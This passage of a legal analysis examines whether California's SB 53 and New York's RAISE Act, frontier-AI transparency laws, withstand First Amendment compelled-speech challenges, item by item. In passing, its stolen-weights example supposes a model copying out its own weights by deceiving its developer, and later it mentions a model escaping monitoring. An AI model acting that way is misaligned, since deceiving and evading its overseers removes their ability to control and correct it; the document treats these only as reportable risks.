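SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification. Oregon's drug price law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld, similarly makes companies explain their own decisions. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention that courts have also applied the lenient Zauderer test to a federal rule that made companies disclose why they were buying back their own shares. Many justifications would be practical, such as the arrival of a better safety test. But if a company dropped a safeguard because it no longer believed in the danger, an honest justification would be an opinion on a disputed subject.

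The transparency report starts with seven items required of every frontier developer: the company's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of these are facts about a product or the terms on which the company offers it. Listing intended uses does reveal a plan, but ordinary product labels, such as those on power tools, do the same.

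A large developer must add summaries of the role of outside evaluators and of the other steps it took under its framework, and these are factual. It must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, which can mix test scores with forecasts and value judgments. The statute does not separate the three. Companies may put all of this in the "system card" or "model card" that many already publish with a new model, which reduces the work but does not change what they must disclose.

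### Anthropic's framework as an example

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to outline its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's announcement summarizes its new Frontier Compliance Framework. Three statements in that summary, and one from a separate policy, show where the state compelled an opinion and where it did not.

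Anthropic states that it assesses and mitigates risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from AI sabotage and loss of control. The state heavily influenced this list, which closely follows the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. But Anthropic is reporting what it assesses, without committing to a view of how likely any of these disasters is.

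The announcement also describes a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities. The statute permits several tiers but does not require them, so the design is Anthropic's own. Each boundary between tiers reflects an opinion about danger, but the company had held such opinions for years, and it describes much of the framework as an evolution of practices it has followed since 2023. The state therefore forced it only to keep publishing a position it had already taken.

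According to the announcement, the framework also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. A court could easily treat these descriptions as factual statements about the company's operations.

The fourth statement comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. In a recent version, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, with a table that matches dangerous capabilities to mitigations. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers. This is an opinion on public policy, and a law that compelled it would probably face strict scrutiny, but SB 53 does not compel it. Anthropic keeps its compliance document separate from the policy that states what it believes best practices should be, so a company can apparently meet the framework requirement without advocating anything.

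But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had little reason to resist the state's description of the problem. A developer whose executives regard loss of control as science fiction would object more to the same headings. The example is also weak evidence about the transparency report, in which a company has to apply its framework to a specific model and summarize the results.

### The challenger's case

A company that wanted to challenge these duties would start with the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only very large disasters of three specified kinds. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the definition also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially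 contribute to the harm.

The challenger would argue that this definition is the legislature's opinion about which AI dangers matter. A company might worry more about mass unemployment, political manipulation or falling behind China. It would still have to organize its public document around the state's category, much as X had to sort posts into categories such as hate speech and misinformation. To apply the state's category, it would also have to decide which risks are "foreseeable and material" and which dangerous information the public can already find.

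Experts also disagree about how likely these disasters are. In findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature referred to advances in AI that "could pose potential catastrophic risk." The wording is cautious, but a company could still portray the law as the state taking a side in an unresolved debate.

The comparison with climate-risk reports is the greatest threat to SB 53. The majority in *Sanchez* objected that SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question," as quoted by WilmerHale. An AI company that assesses catastrophic risk must also predict events that have never happened and depend partly on what other people do, such as whether a terrorist group will get past its safeguards. SB 53 requires the company to explain how the risk affects its decisions, as SB 261 did for climate change. Assessing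 a risk and reducing it before release also resembles the assessments of harm to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice*.

Finally, the challenger would argue that the documents are not commercial speech because they do not address buyers. SB 53's findings, as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules and cases, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to inform the government and the public, and the passage does not mention customers or investors. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 described transparency as a way to ensure safety and accountability. That is a reason to inform citizens rather than customers, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought the model that helped cause it.

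California could answer some of this by saying that a skeptical company may write that it considers a risk negligible. But the state's similar argument in *X Corp.*, about companies with no policy on hate speech, failed. A company's statement that loss of control is not worth testing for would reveal its opinion as clearly as a detailed plan to prevent it.

### The state's case

The words that most help California defend the law are "used by the large frontier developer," in the clause on thresholds. A company that thinks the usual fears are exaggerated can set its thresholds high and explain them in its own words. The state does not set a danger level, require an estimate of the probability of disaster, or supply a sentence for the company to repeat. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, California wrote the text of the notice that unlicensed pregnancy centers had to display.

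The framework also describes the company's own products and policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that tests AI models, counted twelve developers that had already published policies of this kind. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Sokhansanj and Arnold read *X Corp.* as suggesting that a law could make platforms disclose their existing moderation policies. If so, a state should be able to require a company to disclose its existing safety policy. The voluntary documents also help to show that companies have an economic motive to publish, which the judges found missing in *X Corp.*

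That evidence has two weaknesses. Companies may have published their policies to influence regulation or keep promises to governments, not because customers asked. And if a court applied strict scrutiny, the same twelve policies would support the argument that voluntary disclosure is a less restrictive alternative, as the *Sanchez* majority found for climate-risk reports. California could reply that the voluntary system has gaps. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at three of the companies it compared, although SB 53 may not cover all three.

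The right to redact trade secrets and security information should defeat most claims that the duty is unduly burdensome. Some disputes will remain, since Latham & Watkins expects developers to have to balance transparency against the risk of exposing valuable information. But redaction does not help a company that objects to expressing an opinion, because unwillingness to state a conclusion is not a permitted ground for redacting it.

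Finally, California argues that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to label anyone's speech as harmful. This distinguishes it from the laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, which required companies to judge political posts or material that children might read. The distinction is less clear for weapons risks, because a company that tests for them must decide which of its model's answers are dangerous, as xAI does with its list of "restricted" questions. Still, the company is judging its own product's answers about making weapons, and it doesn't have to take sides on anything ordinary users want to debate.

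#### Which side is stronger

California has the better argument on the framework, though the challenger does on parts of the transparency report. A framework mostly records existing procedures, even if opinions influenced their design. The emissions reports in *Sanchez* survived partly because they contained facts about a company's operations that matter to investors. Facts about how an AI company prevents theft or misuse should matter to investors too, since a disaster could lead to ruinous lawsuits. Business customers also have reasons to care about a model's safeguards.

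But California made a similar argument about investors in defense of SB 261 and lost, so investors' interest in a subject does not make every compelled forecast commercial speech. A summary concluding that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe looks more like a climate-risk report than an emissions figure. The state's main response is that the climate reports combined prediction with political controversy. A forecast about whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is mostly technical, and a company can make it without predicting legislation or defending its business strategy. That response is reasonable but would be less persuasive for a forecast about loss of control, where the disagreement is deeper and technical tests settle less.

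Even if a court treated all of the documents as commercial speech, California would need evidence that publishing them helps prevent catastrophes. A judge who followed Judge Bernal's reasoning would apply the Central Hudson test, since SB 53 has even less to do with misleading advertising than the training data law does. Preventing mass casualties is a substantial interest, but it is harder to prove that publication directly advances it. In *Sanchez*, the state had studies showing that emissions fell after companies began to report them, and nobody can yet produce a comparable study of AI catastrophes.

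Both sides of that dispute could cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It concedes that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability and discusses "transparency washing," in which disclosure substitutes for real improvement. A company could quote that passage against the state. But the report also argues that publication makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society groups and academics can examine the same information. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined published policies and identified weaknesses such as the near absence of commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This shows that outsiders can use frameworks to find problems, but not that companies then fix them.

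### Does scientific disagreement make a disclosure controversial?

Under the Zauderer test, a required disclosure must be "uncontroversial," so a company would want to argue that disagreement among AI experts disqualifies the whole framework. The Ninth Circuit's decisions on health warnings offer some support for that argument, but not enough to disqualify the whole framework.

In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the phone radiation case, disagreement about the danger did not make the notice controversial. In the later rulings on acrylamide and glyphosate, it did. As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, the debate over those chemicals had much less to do with politics or free speech than the disputes in *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*

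The decisions are easier to reconcile if what matters is whether experts dispute the required statement itself or only the underlying subject. Berkeley's notice that a phone might exceed federal radiation guidelines could be true whether or not the radiation was harmful. The cancer warnings came from California's Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn people about chemicals the state lists as causing cancer, and scientists disagreed about the danger that sellers had to announce.

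On that reading, scientific dispute alone should not make an SB 53 framework controversial. Suppose a company writes that it tests whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and that it will delay releasing any model that scores above a certain level. That statement is true or false however likely a biological attack is, so people who disagree about the risk can still verify it. SB 53 also does not require a warning label. A company can report that its tests found no material risk, which a glyphosate seller could not do on its Proposition 65 warning.

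Risk summaries are more vulnerable to challenge. Proposition 65 forced companies to endorse a disputed claim. The AI laws let a company choose its own conclusion, but they still force it to reach one on a disputed question, or at least to publish the one it reached. A court could rely on the acrylamide and glyphosate rulings to deny lenient review to those conclusions, even if it sees nothing political in them.

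*NIFLA* adds another difficulty. The notice required of licensed clinics was true, but the Supreme Court still found its subject too controversial. If AI catastrophe became as partisan as abortion, a company could argue that having to publish even an accurate description of its procedures forces it to join the debate. That argument would stretch *NIFLA*, because the clinics had to advertise services that they opposed and that other people provided, while a developer describes its own work.

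A disclosure requirement that fails the Zauderer test could still survive. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that some courts then apply the Central Hudson test when a required commercial statement is controversial. The state would have to prove more, but it would avoid strict scrutiny as long as the speech was still commercial.

### What policy lawyers have concluded

The law firm Akerman has published the most direct analysis, although it concerns an Illinois bill, SB 315, which had passed both houses and was awaiting the governor's signature at the time. The bill's framework and transparency report requirements closely follow California's, and it adds annual outside audits. Akerman thought the disclosures looked factual because companies would report the protocols they had adopted, the auditors' findings and any incidents. It expected a challenger to raise compelled speech but thought the drafters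 had written the bill with such a challenge in mind.

Akerman contrasted the bill with AB 587, which made platforms reveal opinions about hate speech, and with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI had argued that Colorado's definition of discrimination was politicized because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado has since repealed that law, which never took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. A definition that concerns weapons of mass destruction and large-scale deaths is much harder to attack as politicized.

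This is a sound account of the framework, but Akerman wrote before *Sanchez* and did not consider the summaries of risk assessments separately. It also observed that nobody seems to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risk. Even if that is true, people can agree that a company needs a policy and still disagree sharply about whether its latest model is dangerous. The climate-risk reports did not survive because they raised the second kind of question.

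Sokhansanj and Arnold were more cautious, concluding that AI transparency laws "are not doomed" but that legislators can no longer assume courts will review factual disclosure requirements leniently. Their article mentions SB 53 but focuses on training data, so they offer general principles without concluding whether the safety frameworks would survive.

### The items from safest to most exposed

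The ranking below assumes that a court would examine each item separately, as the Ninth Circuit did with emissions and climate-risk reports. A company would therefore have a better chance if it challenged only the risk summaries than if it asked a court to strike down every item, from release dates to cybersecurity.

| Rank | Required content | Type of statement | Reason for its position |
|---|---|---|---|
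| 1 | Contact details, release date, languages and output types | Fact | Ordinary product information |
| 2 | Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Fact | Similar to product instructions and terms of service |
| 3 | Security of model weights, internal governance and incident response | Fact | The company's own procedures; sensitive details can be redacted |
| 4 | Use of outside evaluators | Fact | A business practice, though naming it may invite criticism |
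| 5 | Standards followed and criteria for updates | Mostly fact | Some judgment about what counts as a best practice |
| 6 | Mitigations and how the company reviews them | Fact, with some value judgment | Safeguards are facts, but their adequacy is open to dispute |
| 7 | Justification for a change to the framework | Explanation, sometimes a value judgment | Concerns the company's own decision, but may reveal its view of the danger |
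| 8 | Risk thresholds | Value judgment expressed as a company rule | The company chooses them, but within the state's category of risk |
| 9 | Approach to risk from internal use | Procedure based on a forecast | Assumes a danger that some experts doubt, with no product on sale |
| 10 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Fact, forecast and value judgment | Closest to the climate-risk reports |

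The first six would probably survive under any test for commercial speech. The next three are likely to survive too, but they depend more on whether a court accepts that a company's own policy is a fact even when it reflects an opinion. The risk summaries could survive or fail, depending on how a court reads the requirement. They would have a good chance if the court read it as covering only what the company tested and what happened. If the court read it as demanding a prediction of catastrophe, it would probably apply strict scrutiny and strike the requirement down.

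### How a legislature could reduce the risk

Following Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to ask for facts instead of judgments would require a modest change to SB 53. The transparency report could list each test the company ran for catastrophic risk, who ran it, the score, and whether the score crossed the company's own threshold. The company could add its interpretation but would not have to. A court could then treat the report much like an emissions figure, because it would record past events.

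Readers would learn less, because a score on an unfamiliar biology test means little to anyone who does not know how the test relates to a real attack, and a company could choose easy tests. The legislature could partly compensate by requiring companies to describe their tests in enough detail for outside experts to interpret the results, though that would lead to more disputes about trade secrets.

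The legislature could make SB 53's documents easier to defend as commercial speech by adding findings that explain why hospitals, banks or investors need safety information. Those findings would connect the disclosures more closely to a product. California honestly states that its purpose is to inform the government and the public, but that leaves the state's lawyers to make the commercial argument themselves.

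The advice against imposing the government's framing is harder to follow. A state can't easily drop its definition of catastrophic risk, because without one a company could fill its framework with trivial dangers. But the state could expressly allow a company to dispute the definition in the same document, or to report that it considers a listed risk too remote to test for. *X Corp.* suggests that such a clause would not be a complete defense, but it would make clear that the state wants to know what a company does about a danger, whether or not the company believes the danger is real.

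## Are incident reports, false-statement bans and whistleblower rules exposed?

The remaining duties are mostly less exposed to First Amendment challenges than the duty to publish safety documents. Incident reports contain mainly facts and go to officials, as accident reports do in many industries, and whistleblower rules mostly protect speech. Confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models are more exposed because they can contain forecasts. The ban on false statements is safe when a state applies it to sales claims and official filings, but much less safe when it covers what a developer says in a public debate.

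### Reports that only officials read

American businesses have long had to report bad news to the government. An employer must tell federal safety officials about a workplace death within eight hours, and an airline must notify crash investigators of an accident immediately. A company that exposes the personal data of more than 500 Californians must send the attorney general a copy of the notice it gives them. Few companies challenge such duties as compelled speech, though the lack of challenges doesn't mean that courts have approved them. A dissenting judge in the D.C. Circuit's *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the conflict minerals case, included securities reporting among the many mandates that "raise no serious First Amendment question."

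The states' best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Full Value, a hedge fund, held more than $100 million in securities, so it had to file quarterly reports of its holdings with the Commission, which normally publishes them. It feared that publicity would drive up the price of shares it still wanted to buy. It asked the Commission for an exemption and for confidential treatment, but refused to hand over the information the Commission needed to decide. It then argued that even a private filing was compelled speech.

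The court disagreed, reasoning that the Commission was the fund's only audience and that Congress was not covertly trying to suppress ideas or manipulate public debate. The judges compared the filing to a tax return and asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to protect confidential information. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the fund's appeal (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*), but that does not mean it endorsed the ruling.

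*Full Value* is a limited precedent for AI laws. The fund objected to listing shares it owned, which required no opinion about them. The court also did not decide whether the Commission could publish the list, because the fund might still have obtained confidential treatment. The D.C. Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in California or New York.

Other courts have given confidentiality less weight. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state had promised to keep the names private. California lost largely because it collected far more names than it used to investigate fraud. The case concerned freedom of association, but the Ninth Circuit cited it in *NetChoice* when it blocked a requirement for confidential assessments of harm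 to children.

These decisions are consistent if the outcome depends on what a report contains and why officials need it. Full Value had to list its shares so that a regulator could do its job, while the businesses in *NetChoice* had to decide which content was harmful to children. An incident report is much more like the fund's filing than the assessments in *NetChoice*.

### An example: stolen model weights

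Suppose a developer discovers in March 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Neither state requires a report yet, because the theft has not caused death or bodily injury. The developer would have to file a report if the model had instead copied out its own weights by deceiving the developer, because serious deception of that kind is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

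On April 10, police tell the company that the thieves used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and that several patients were injured. The developer now has to report to both states:

- **New York:** Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, the developer has 72 hours from the time it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It must report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by April 13.
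- **California:** The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, so it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by April 25.
- **Either state, if the danger continues:** If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The emergency alert does not replace the ordinary report. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says this about New York's law, and a California Legislature committee analysis says the same about SB 53.

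Both states ask for the same four items. The date of the incident and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model are facts. Most of the "short and plain statement" of what happened is also factual, including how the intruders got in and which files they copied.

The fourth item, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, requires some judgment. The company must explain why it thinks the theft resulted in the injuries, even though the hospital may have neglected its own security or the attackers may have also used other tools. Insurers and accident investigators routinely make such judgments about cause, and making this one does not require a position on AI policy. A report about a deceptive model would require more judgment, because the company would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

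A short deadline can also force a company to guess. Eden, in *New York's RAISE Act*, argues that 72 hours is too short to investigate a complex incident, so a developer must either file an inaccurate report or miss the deadline. Trade groups made a similar complaint about California's 15-day deadline. Eden wrote before the March amendment and saw no protection for honest early reports that the company later corrects. The act's final text lets developers amend their reports, and its false-statement ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Both provisions weaken the objection that the state forces companies to say things they do not yet believe.

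The incident reporting duty would therefore probably survive. If a court followed *Full Value*, the state would need only a rational reason for it. Even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a good case. The developer may be the only one who knows that the attackers used its model, so officials may be unable to respond unless it reports the incident. Voluntary reporting would miss incidents that companies preferred to keep quiet.

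The narrow definition of an incident also makes this duty easier to defend. A late amendment, described in the California Legislature analysis, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, so companies have fewer hypothetical dangers to assess.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

The quarterly summaries that large developers must send to the state are harder to defend. A summary may cover the chance that a model will escape its developer's control while writing code or running experiments inside the company. Such an assessment can be as much a forecast as anything in the public transparency report.

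An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these internal assessments public, according to the California Legislature analysis. A late amendment instead required companies to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. That brought the duty closer to the one in *Full Value*, since a document the public never sees can hardly distort public debate.

But confidentiality also makes it harder for the state to argue that the summaries are commercial speech. Courts apply the easier tests to commercial speech mainly because it informs buyers and investors, and neither group will read these summaries. The drug price reports in *Stolfi* also went to the state, but they concerned the price of a product on sale. A court that declined to follow *Full Value* might apply strict scrutiny.

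California would still have a reasonable defense. Outsiders cannot observe how a company uses a model in its own laboratory, so the state has few other ways to learn about the danger, and inspections would be more intrusive. The duty also covers only conclusions the company has already reached in its own assessments.

The donor case suggests that a challenger would attack SB 53's internal-risk summaries. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but only to receive and protect the summaries. A judge might ask why the state needs the summaries every three months if nobody has to act on them. New York's position is somewhat better because its office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

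Security is another concern. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature analysis, trade groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. A court would probably take that risk seriously, because in the donor case California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential filings online. SB 53 limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but this protects the summaries only if the office enforces the limit.

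New York's confidentiality rule also contains an apparent drafting error. It exempts from public records requests any report on internal risk made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. If it did not, someone could request the summaries, and *Full Value* would help New York much less. If the office used its rulemaking power to make developers publish information about past incidents, the state would have to defend that rule separately, because *Full Value* left public disclosure undecided.

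### The ban on false statements

Both laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban restricts speech instead of compelling it, so the Zauderer test does not apply. The ban also covers large developers' claims about whether they follow their own frameworks.

The false-statement ban is safest from First Amendment challenge when it applies to sales claims, because misleading commercial speech gets no protection under the Central Hudson test. If a sales representative told a hospital that a model had refused every request for help with weapons, when the company's tests showed that it often complied, the state could punish the claim as it could a lie about a car's brakes. Lies in an incident report are also easy to punish, because laws against deceiving officials are long established.

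But the ban extends beyond sales and official reports, and could apply to an executive who testifies against an AI bill or a company scientist who debates loss of control on a podcast. Most of that speech is not commercial, so the state would have to reconcile the ban with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck the act down six to three, without a majority opinion. Four justices rejected the idea that false statements are generally outside the First Amendment. They distinguished laws against fraud, perjury and lying to officials, which require more than falsehood alone. They also thought the government could expose such lies by publishing a database of medal winners.

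Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a more flexible test. They thought the government had more leeway to punish lies about easily verifiable facts. They worried more about laws against false statements on subjects such as history or social science, because officials could use those laws to punish opinions they disliked.

A claim about catastrophic risk can be a statement of fact or a prediction. "We tested this model for biological weapons risk last month" is a factual statement that investigators can easily verify if they can see the company's records. "This model could never cause a catastrophe" is a prediction about which experts may disagree. If the attorney general prosecuted a company for that prediction because he thought it too optimistic, the company would have a strong defense under *Alvarez*.

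For statements about test results, the states have a better case than the federal government had in *Alvarez*. Outsiders cannot check a company's unpublished tests the way anyone could check a list of medal winners, so more speech is a poor remedy for lies about the results. The false statement must also be material, and developers often have money at stake. But neither law requires proof that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm, which fraud laws often require.

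In a late amendment to answer industry concerns, California added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception protects a researcher who relies on a test that later proves faulty. It should also protect most opinions on open scientific questions, since a view that respected experts share is hard to call unreasonable. An executive who dismissed loss of control as science fiction would probably be protected, unless his own staff had just told him that a model had escaped its monitoring.

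The exception does not protect someone who is sincere but careless, because the statement must also be reasonable. In libel cases, the Constitution protects falsehoods about public officials, including careless ones, unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A developer could argue that its statements about AI policy deserve the same protection. New York's June 2025 text punished only knowing falsehoods and would have been easier to defend on this point. Neither law states who must prove good faith, and a company that had to prove its own good faith might avoid the subject.

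A court would therefore be unlikely to strike down the whole ban in a facial challenge after *Moody*, because the ban has many legitimate applications. A developer facing a penalty for an argument in a political debate would have a better chance with an as-applied challenge. Courts could also read the ban narrowly to cover only factual claims. Smaller companies face less risk, at least in New York. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the state's act provides no way to enforce this part of the ban against developers below the revenue threshold.

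New York legislators may soon make statements about AI risk easier to investigate. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July and referred to a committee, would make large developers hire outside verifiers every year. The verifiers would compare the company's statements about catastrophic risk with their own findings and publish a summary, which the company would have to link to on its website. The link requirement could raise its own compelled speech claim, because the Supreme Court has held that a state may not force a utility to distribute an outside group's newsletter with its bills. Unlike that newsletter, however, the summary would cover the developer's own compliance rather than another group's views.

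### Whistleblower rules

SB 53's whistleblower rules raise fewer free speech problems because they mostly stop employers from silencing people. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it does not prevent a private company from firing an employee who speaks out. SB 53 adds some protection by forbidding a frontier developer to punish a covered employee for certain reports, or to use a contract or policy to prevent those reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

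The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not interviews with journalists.

Under *FAIR*, explaining the message behind conduct does not turn it into protected speech, so a company cannot make a firing protected speech by calling it an expression of disapproval. The ban on gag clauses regulates contract terms, which is also a familiar kind of business rule. The company can still publicly deny a whistleblower's accusation, as long as it does not violate the false-statement ban.

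These rules can also lead to the disclosure of events the company does not have to report. In the stolen weights example, a security employee could tell the attorney general about the theft before anyone was injured, if he had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

#### Required notices and updates

The remaining objection concerns what SB 53 requires companies to tell their own staff. A frontier developer must give covered employees a clear notice of their rights and responsibilities. It can either keep the notice posted at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and have employees acknowledge it. Large developers must also send the monthly updates that come with their anonymous reporting channel, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

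A challenger could cite the D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013). The National Labor Relations Board had ordered nearly six million employers to put up a poster about workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. The court struck down the order under a provision of federal labor law that protects employers' speech, which it interpreted using the First Amendment's compelled speech cases. The ruling supports a right not to post a government message, but it did not directly hold that the poster violated the First Amendment.

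The case is also less useful to challengers than it was in 2013. The D.C. Circuit later listed it among decisions that had confined the Zauderer test to correcting misleading advertising, and acknowledged that the full court had since broadened the test. Many employers also opposed unions and objected to advertising them, whereas SB 53's notice only describes employees' legal protections, and the company can write it in its own words. If a state may forbid retaliation, it can probably require employers to tell employees about the ban, as employers already do for laws on wages and workplace safety.

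The monthly updates should survive for similar reasons. They cover the status of the company's own investigation and the steps it has taken, and they go only to the person who reported the problem. A court could treat them as incidental to the duty to run a reporting channel, like the emails that law schools had to send for military recruiters in *FAIR*.

#### What the late amendments removed

Critics have focused on how few people SB 53 protects. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Legislature analysis confirms that amendments removed contractors, so the special protections do not cover outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of these outsiders may learn of a danger before most of the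 company's staff do.

Industry groups, by contrast, argued in the letter quoted in the same analysis that existing whistleblower law was adequate and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. But uncertainty about the phrase mainly makes a company more cautious about punishing employees, which is a weak basis for claiming that the state is restricting the company's own speech.

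Legislators had no good free speech reason to remove contractors from whistleblower protections, because protecting them would have let more people speak without requiring much more speech from companies. New York has no whistleblower rules, so it at least avoids the objection about notices.

### What would stand if the framework duty fell

Both laws have severability clauses. If a court finds a provision of SB 53 or one of its applications invalid, everything that can work without it remains in effect. The New York State Senate text limits such a ruling to the clause, sentence or other part directly involved in the case.

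These clauses help the states but do not settle the question. California courts also ask whether the invalid words can be cleanly removed, whether the remaining rules can work without them, and whether the legislature would have adopted those rules alone. New York courts ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest enforced. The answer is probably yes in both states, because the findings in both laws give incident reporting a separate purpose of alerting officials to emerging dangers.

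If a court struck down the entire framework duty, the other duties would be affected as follows:

| Duty | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Would stand, because the definition of an incident does not depend on a framework |
| Basic transparency report | Would stand |
| Large developers' risk summaries in the transparency report | Would lose most of their content, because they cover assessments made under the framework |
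| Confidential summaries of internal risk | Would stand, but companies could avoid them by not assessing the risk |
| False-statement ban | Would stand; the part about frameworks could still apply to voluntary ones |
| Whistleblower rules (California) | Would stand, but breaking a promise in a framework would no longer violate the act |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Would stand |

A court that objected only to compelled publication could also strike just that requirement and keep the duty to write and follow a framework. Companies would then have to follow safety plans that the public could not read. New York's office could still obtain the plans through its rulemaking power, but California's attorney general would depend heavily on whistleblowers to learn whether a company had broken its own rules.

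## Does dropping the conduct rules weaken the disclosure rules that remain?

Removing SB 1047's conduct duties probably weakened the defense of one disclosure, the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, and left most of the others about as defensible as before. A challenger to SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act could use the missing conduct duties to argue that a report is easier to defend when officials need it to enforce another rule, that a state worried about a danger should regulate it directly, and that a law consisting mostly of disclosure duties has little left if a court strikes them down.

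### Reports that support a conduct rule

An airline mechanic who checks a plane's brakes has to sign a log. Few people would call this requirement a speech rule, even though the log contains words, because inspectors need it to find out whether anyone checked the brakes. If the government repealed the duty to check the brakes and instead made airlines publish an account of how they think about brake failure, a court would have more reason to treat the new requirement as a direct rule on speech.

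SB 1047 would have required several documents that resemble the log. Test records would have shown whether a developer had done its tests, and the signed compliance statement would have helped the attorney general decide whether to investigate. Developers would also have had to assess in that statement the harm a model might cause, which mattered legally because the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

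SB 53 requires a similar assessment in the public transparency report but has no general ban on dangerous releases. A developer can publish a summary that describes a grave risk and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbids that. California can therefore no longer argue that it needs the assessment to enforce such a ban.

But the conduct rules would not have protected many of SB 1047's publication requirements from a First Amendment challenge. In its 2024 *NetChoice* decision, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat risk assessments as incidental to California's rules on children's data, even though businesses also had to plan how to reduce the risks they found. The attorney general could have enforced SB 1047's release ban using assessments that the public never saw. Publishing the safety protocol mainly served readers outside government, so a court would probably have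 treated the duty to publish it as a speech rule in 2024 too.

States have also won without a conduct rule. SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions without limiting them, and the Oregon law that the Ninth Circuit upheld requires drug companies to report price increases without forbidding them. Both states persuaded the court that the information was commercial speech. California would have to make the same argument for most of SB 53's documents, and the lack of conduct rules has little bearing on that argument.

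### Direct regulation as an alternative

In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit majority considered whether California could have achieved the aims of its climate-risk law, SB 261, with less burden on speech. According to Morrison Foerster, the majority treated the state's two aims separately, reasoning that California could have informed investors by offering incentives for voluntary disclosure and reduced emissions by regulating them directly.

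A challenger would apply the same reasoning to AI. If California wants to prevent a catastrophe, it could order developers to protect their weights from theft, keep a shutdown capability and hold back dangerous models, without making them publish anything. The California Legislature accepted in SB 53's findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The challenger could ask why the state compelled developers to speak without also requiring them to take that care.

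#### Does the veto matter?

Newsom's veto of the direct rule would do little to help California defend its disclosure rules. Courts ask what a state could enact, and if a veto made an alternative unavailable, a governor could protect any speech rule by vetoing the alternatives. Both houses passed SB 1047, which suggests a direct rule was a realistic option.

The reasons for the veto are more relevant, because an alternative to a speech rule has to serve the state's aim about as well as the rule does. Newsom objected mainly to the vetoed bill's threshold, but SB 53 kept the computing-power part of that threshold. A judge could therefore ask why this flaw ruled out a conduct law but not a disclosure law.

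#### Would a direct rule burden speech less?

California has a better answer when the direct rule would itself raise a free speech problem. A company that regards releasing a model as publication can't easily argue that a ban on release burdens speech less than a required report does. It could make the two claims in the alternative, and a trade association could avoid the inconsistency by making only one. Even so, a judge who thought models were speech would probably consider the ban the heavier burden.

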